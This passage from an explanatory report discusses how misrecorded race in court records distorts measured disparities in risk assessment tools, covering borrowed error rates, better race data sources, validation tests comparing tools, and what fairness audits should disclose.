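Medical researchers face the same problem. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* defines error rates separately for people with and without a disease, within each subgroup of patients. When *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* estimated how accurately diagnostic codes identified hepatitis C in white and non-white patients, it increased the validation sample 100-fold so that each subgroup would have enough people. Among patients with the code, 38% of white patients and 66% of non-white patients had the disease.

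### Borrowing error rates

A court might prefer to use error rates from a published study. According to *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, error estimates from a random sample of a study can plausibly be applied to the full study, but a sample from elsewhere gives less assurance. Officers' habits, the categories on forms, and the racial mix may differ there.

The factor depends on the racial mix as well as on how often officers make mistakes. In the county court's file, 25% of Black people and 12.5% of white people have the wrong race entry, and the factor is 0.6. In a neighbouring county with the same two error rates, but where only a tenth of defendants are Black, the factor would be 0.37, so a measured gap of 6 points would mean a true gap of 16 points instead of 10. A court that must borrow estimates from elsewhere should therefore borrow the share of each true group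 that officials mislabel and combine it with an estimate of its own racial mix. It should not borrow the purities, because they depend on the racial mix of the place they came from.

Mislabelling rates can also differ greatly between agencies. In Finlay and colleagues' data, there were about 590 Hispanic defendants for every 100 that courts recorded as Hispanic, but about 140 Hispanic prisoners for every 100 that prisons recorded as Hispanic. Correcting court data with the prison figures would miss most Hispanic defendants. Oregon courts recorded 90% of Black defendants as Black, compared with 97% across the ten states studied. Error rates from Texas prisons would be little use in Ohio, whose prison data have no Hispanic category.

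An impossible answer is a warning that borrowed rates do not fit, though a plausible answer doesn't prove that they do. For example, if both purities were 0.55, the county court's recorded flag rates of 29% and 23% would imply true rates of 56% and −4%.

An analyst without usable validation data can report results for a range of assumed errors, as Wastvedt and colleagues do. If the court had reason to believe that the factor was between 0.5 and 0.8 and that errors were unrelated to flags, it could report a gap of 7.5 to 12 points, before allowing for sampling error. This range depends on those assumptions, so the court should not present its midpoint as an estimate.

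### Sources of better race data

The court could ask defendants their race, match its file to census or school records, compare several entries for the same person, or infer race from names and addresses.

| Source | Cost | Privacy limits | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people | High for each person | People can refuse, and staff should keep answers out of the case file | Refusals, and answers that vary with time and setting |
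| Census or school records | Long approval process, then low for each person | Researchers may have to work in a secure facility and release only approved totals | Failed matches, old answers and different categories |
| Repeated agency records | Low | Staff need names or other identifiers to link the entries | Mistakes that officials repeat, and people with only one entry |
| Names and addresses | Very low | Nobody has to be contacted, but analysts make guesses about people who may not know | Bias that more records do not remove |

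When self-reported race is the standard, the most direct method is to ask people their race. This is practical for a few hundred people but much harder for everyone. Finlay and colleagues cite a review of 13 states that changed where they counted prisoners for redistricting. Only one state's prison agency recorded race and ethnicity in line with federal guidelines, and according to the review, asking all prisoners again would be costly. Voluntary surveys can also get few responses, as LinkedIn found.

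LinkedIn's system shows how an organisation can limit access to self-reported answers about race. Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe a method in which the team with the race data and the team with the performance data exchange encrypted records, so neither learns how any individual's race and results are linked. Members can opt out, and the software randomly changes about 5% of the answers. If all six racial categories were the same size, these changes alone would shrink a gap between two groups by only about 6%. The company knows the rate, so it can correct for the changes.

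Matching to existing records can cover far more people than a new survey, and it doesn't rely on them to respond. Finlay and colleagues had data on more than 1.5 million defendants, enough to estimate error rates by year and state, although many of the defendants' census answers were old.

The best way to find inconsistencies is to compare repeated records of the same person's race, such as those for a driver stopped more than once. If there are two possible races, two officers are equally likely to record the wrong one, their errors are independent, and 9% of pairs disagree, then about 5% of entries are wrong. If officers tend to make the same mistakes, the true rate is higher, but the pairs alone are not enough to estimate how much higher.

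Names are the cheapest source of information about race. The Census Bureau's surname table includes only names that appear at least 100 times and uses only a few broad groups, but Chasalow and colleagues offer free software that can instead use lists of names typical of each group. In Florida, a few hundred names per group provided nearly all the benefit. But in simulations, Fisher and colleagues found that the common estimators converge on the wrong value no matter how many records they use.

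*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) drew each person's race at random from a classifier's probabilities 500 times, then calculated intervals from the spread of the results. For geographic outcomes, the intervals contained the true racial gap in 5 of 12 comparisons, and the estimates missed it by 6.6 points on average. For party registration, the intervals contained the true gap in none of 6 comparisons, and the estimates missed it by 24.5 points on average. The intervals accounted for uncertainty about each person's race but assumed that the classifier's probabilities were right. A court could use names to choose its validation sample, but it should measure the error with a source other than names.

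### Showing only that a tool is better

To show only that tool B has a smaller gap than tool A, the court does not need to know the attenuation factor if it tests both tools on the same people with the same race entries. If it compares two years instead, it must check that the factor did not change between them.

The court can start by checking the forms, software and staff instructions for changes, but a small validation sample from each year is better. With 120 people from each recorded group in each year, the court would probably detect a fall in the factor from 0.8 to 0.6. It could easily miss a fall from 0.8 to 0.7, which would make an unchanged gap look 12.5% smaller.

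The court must also test whether errors in recorded race are related to the tools' flags. Among people of the same self-reported race who were not rearrested, it can compare how often each tool flags those whose race was recorded correctly and those whose race was recorded incorrectly. To compare the tools, the court mainly needs to know whether moving from A to B changes both groups' flag rates by the same amount. If it does, any relationship between errors and flags is the same for both tools and cancels out in the comparison.

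In the original example, the true gap in false positive rates was 15 points for tool A and 7 for tool B, but the recorded gap was 9 points for A and 4.2 for B, a reduction of 4.8 from A to B. Errors in recorded race that are related to the flags could produce that whole reduction with no true improvement. For that to happen, the flag rate would have to fall by about 7.5 points more among people recorded as Black than among people of the same true race recorded as white.

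The court should therefore test whether it can rule out a difference of 7.5 points. A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the sample was too small. If tool B flags only people whom tool A also flagged, a sample of 200 Black and 200 white defendants would give a margin of error of about 8 points, which is slightly too large. With 400 of each, the margin would be about 6 points, so a measured difference near zero would support the claim that B is better. The recorded gaps also have sampling error, so the court would need somewhat more people if its file was small.

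There is a cheaper test when few people's flags change. In this example, moving from tool A to tool B removes the flags of 178 people who were not rearrested, 108 Black and 70 white. Everyone else gets the same result from both tools. The court can ask only those 178 people their race, then calculate:

reduction in gap = 108 ÷ 600 − 70 ÷ 700 = 8 points

If the court knew that 600 Black and 700 white defendants were not rearrested, finding the race of a random sample of 100 of the 178 people would give a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 11.5 points for the reduction. Even if the true totals were 700 Black and 600 white defendants, finding the race of all 178 would still show a reduction of nearly 4 points. This test works regardless of how the errors in recorded race arose.

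The court should run either test on the final version of the tool, with people whose records were not used to train or choose it, because the search for a fairer tool may have tuned it to the errors in recorded race.

### What an audit has to disclose

Incomplete race data can also affect which tool an audit recommends. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested this with four prediction tasks based on US census survey data, such as predicting income or employment. Each audit compared an ordinary model with four methods meant to make it fairer, then chose one. Tomar hid the race and sex labels of 20% to 100% of people while training and adjusting the models.

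Audits with missing labels gave a different recommendation from audits with complete labels in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. When Tomar reran the complete-label audits with a different random seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8% of comparisons, so the first figure alone does not show that missing labels make audits unreliable. The reruns also drew different people from the data, while the missing-label comparisons used the same people, so the 53.8% reflects more than randomness in the algorithms.

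When Tomar hid every label, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons. Two of the methods had no groups to work with, so they produced the same model as ordinary training, and the audit chose among the identical models by alphabetical order. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

One method was a form of the equalized odds repair. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a race or sex gap by at least 1 point, it either widened a gap between groups defined by both race and sex or lowered accuracy for the worst-served of those groups. The same happened in 55.0% of such cases among ordinary models that differed only in their random seed. But few of the repaired models would have passed the audit's accuracy rule, and among those that would have, the rate was 61.7%, which was statistically indistinguishable from 55.0%. The repair lowered accuracy by 13.3 points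 on average, and the loss was about as large for the whole population as for the worst-served group.

Tomar proposes that an audit report disclose nine things. The first three are the methods it compared, the rule for choosing among them, and any methods that gave identical predictions. The next three are how often a rerun changes the result, how many people have a known race, and whether missing labels are more common in some groups. The last three are the gaps between groups defined by more than one trait, which group is served worst, and the accuracy for that group. New York City's law on automated hiring tools already requires some of these disclosures, including the number of people whose demographic category is unknown. Tomar has not yet tested the list with regulators or other readers.

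The experiment hid correct race labels but did not introduce wrong ones, and it used complete labels to measure the gaps. It therefore shows how missing data affect the choice of a model, but not how much misrecorded race distorts a measured disparity. An audit based on police entries would also have to report how often those entries are wrong.

### A reporting checklist

Some of what a study needs depends on its claim, but every study should state its definition of race, the source and dates of the race entries, the number of people with multiracial, missing or unmatched entries, and whether the disparity is a difference or a ratio.

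| Claim | What the study should report |
|---|---|
| Direction | The recorded gaps being compared; evidence that recording practice and racial mix were stable, or that the comparison used the same records; how strongly errors would have to be related to the decisions to reverse the result, and whether the validation sample rules that out |
| Bounds | The lowest and highest gap; every assumption used to narrow the range; sampling error at both ends; whether the range includes zero or the court's tolerance |
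| Point estimate | The uncorrected and corrected gaps; the size and design of the validation sample; error rates by group, decision and outcome, with checks for differences between recording officers; an interval that includes uncertainty in those rates; for borrowed rates, the evidence that they apply |
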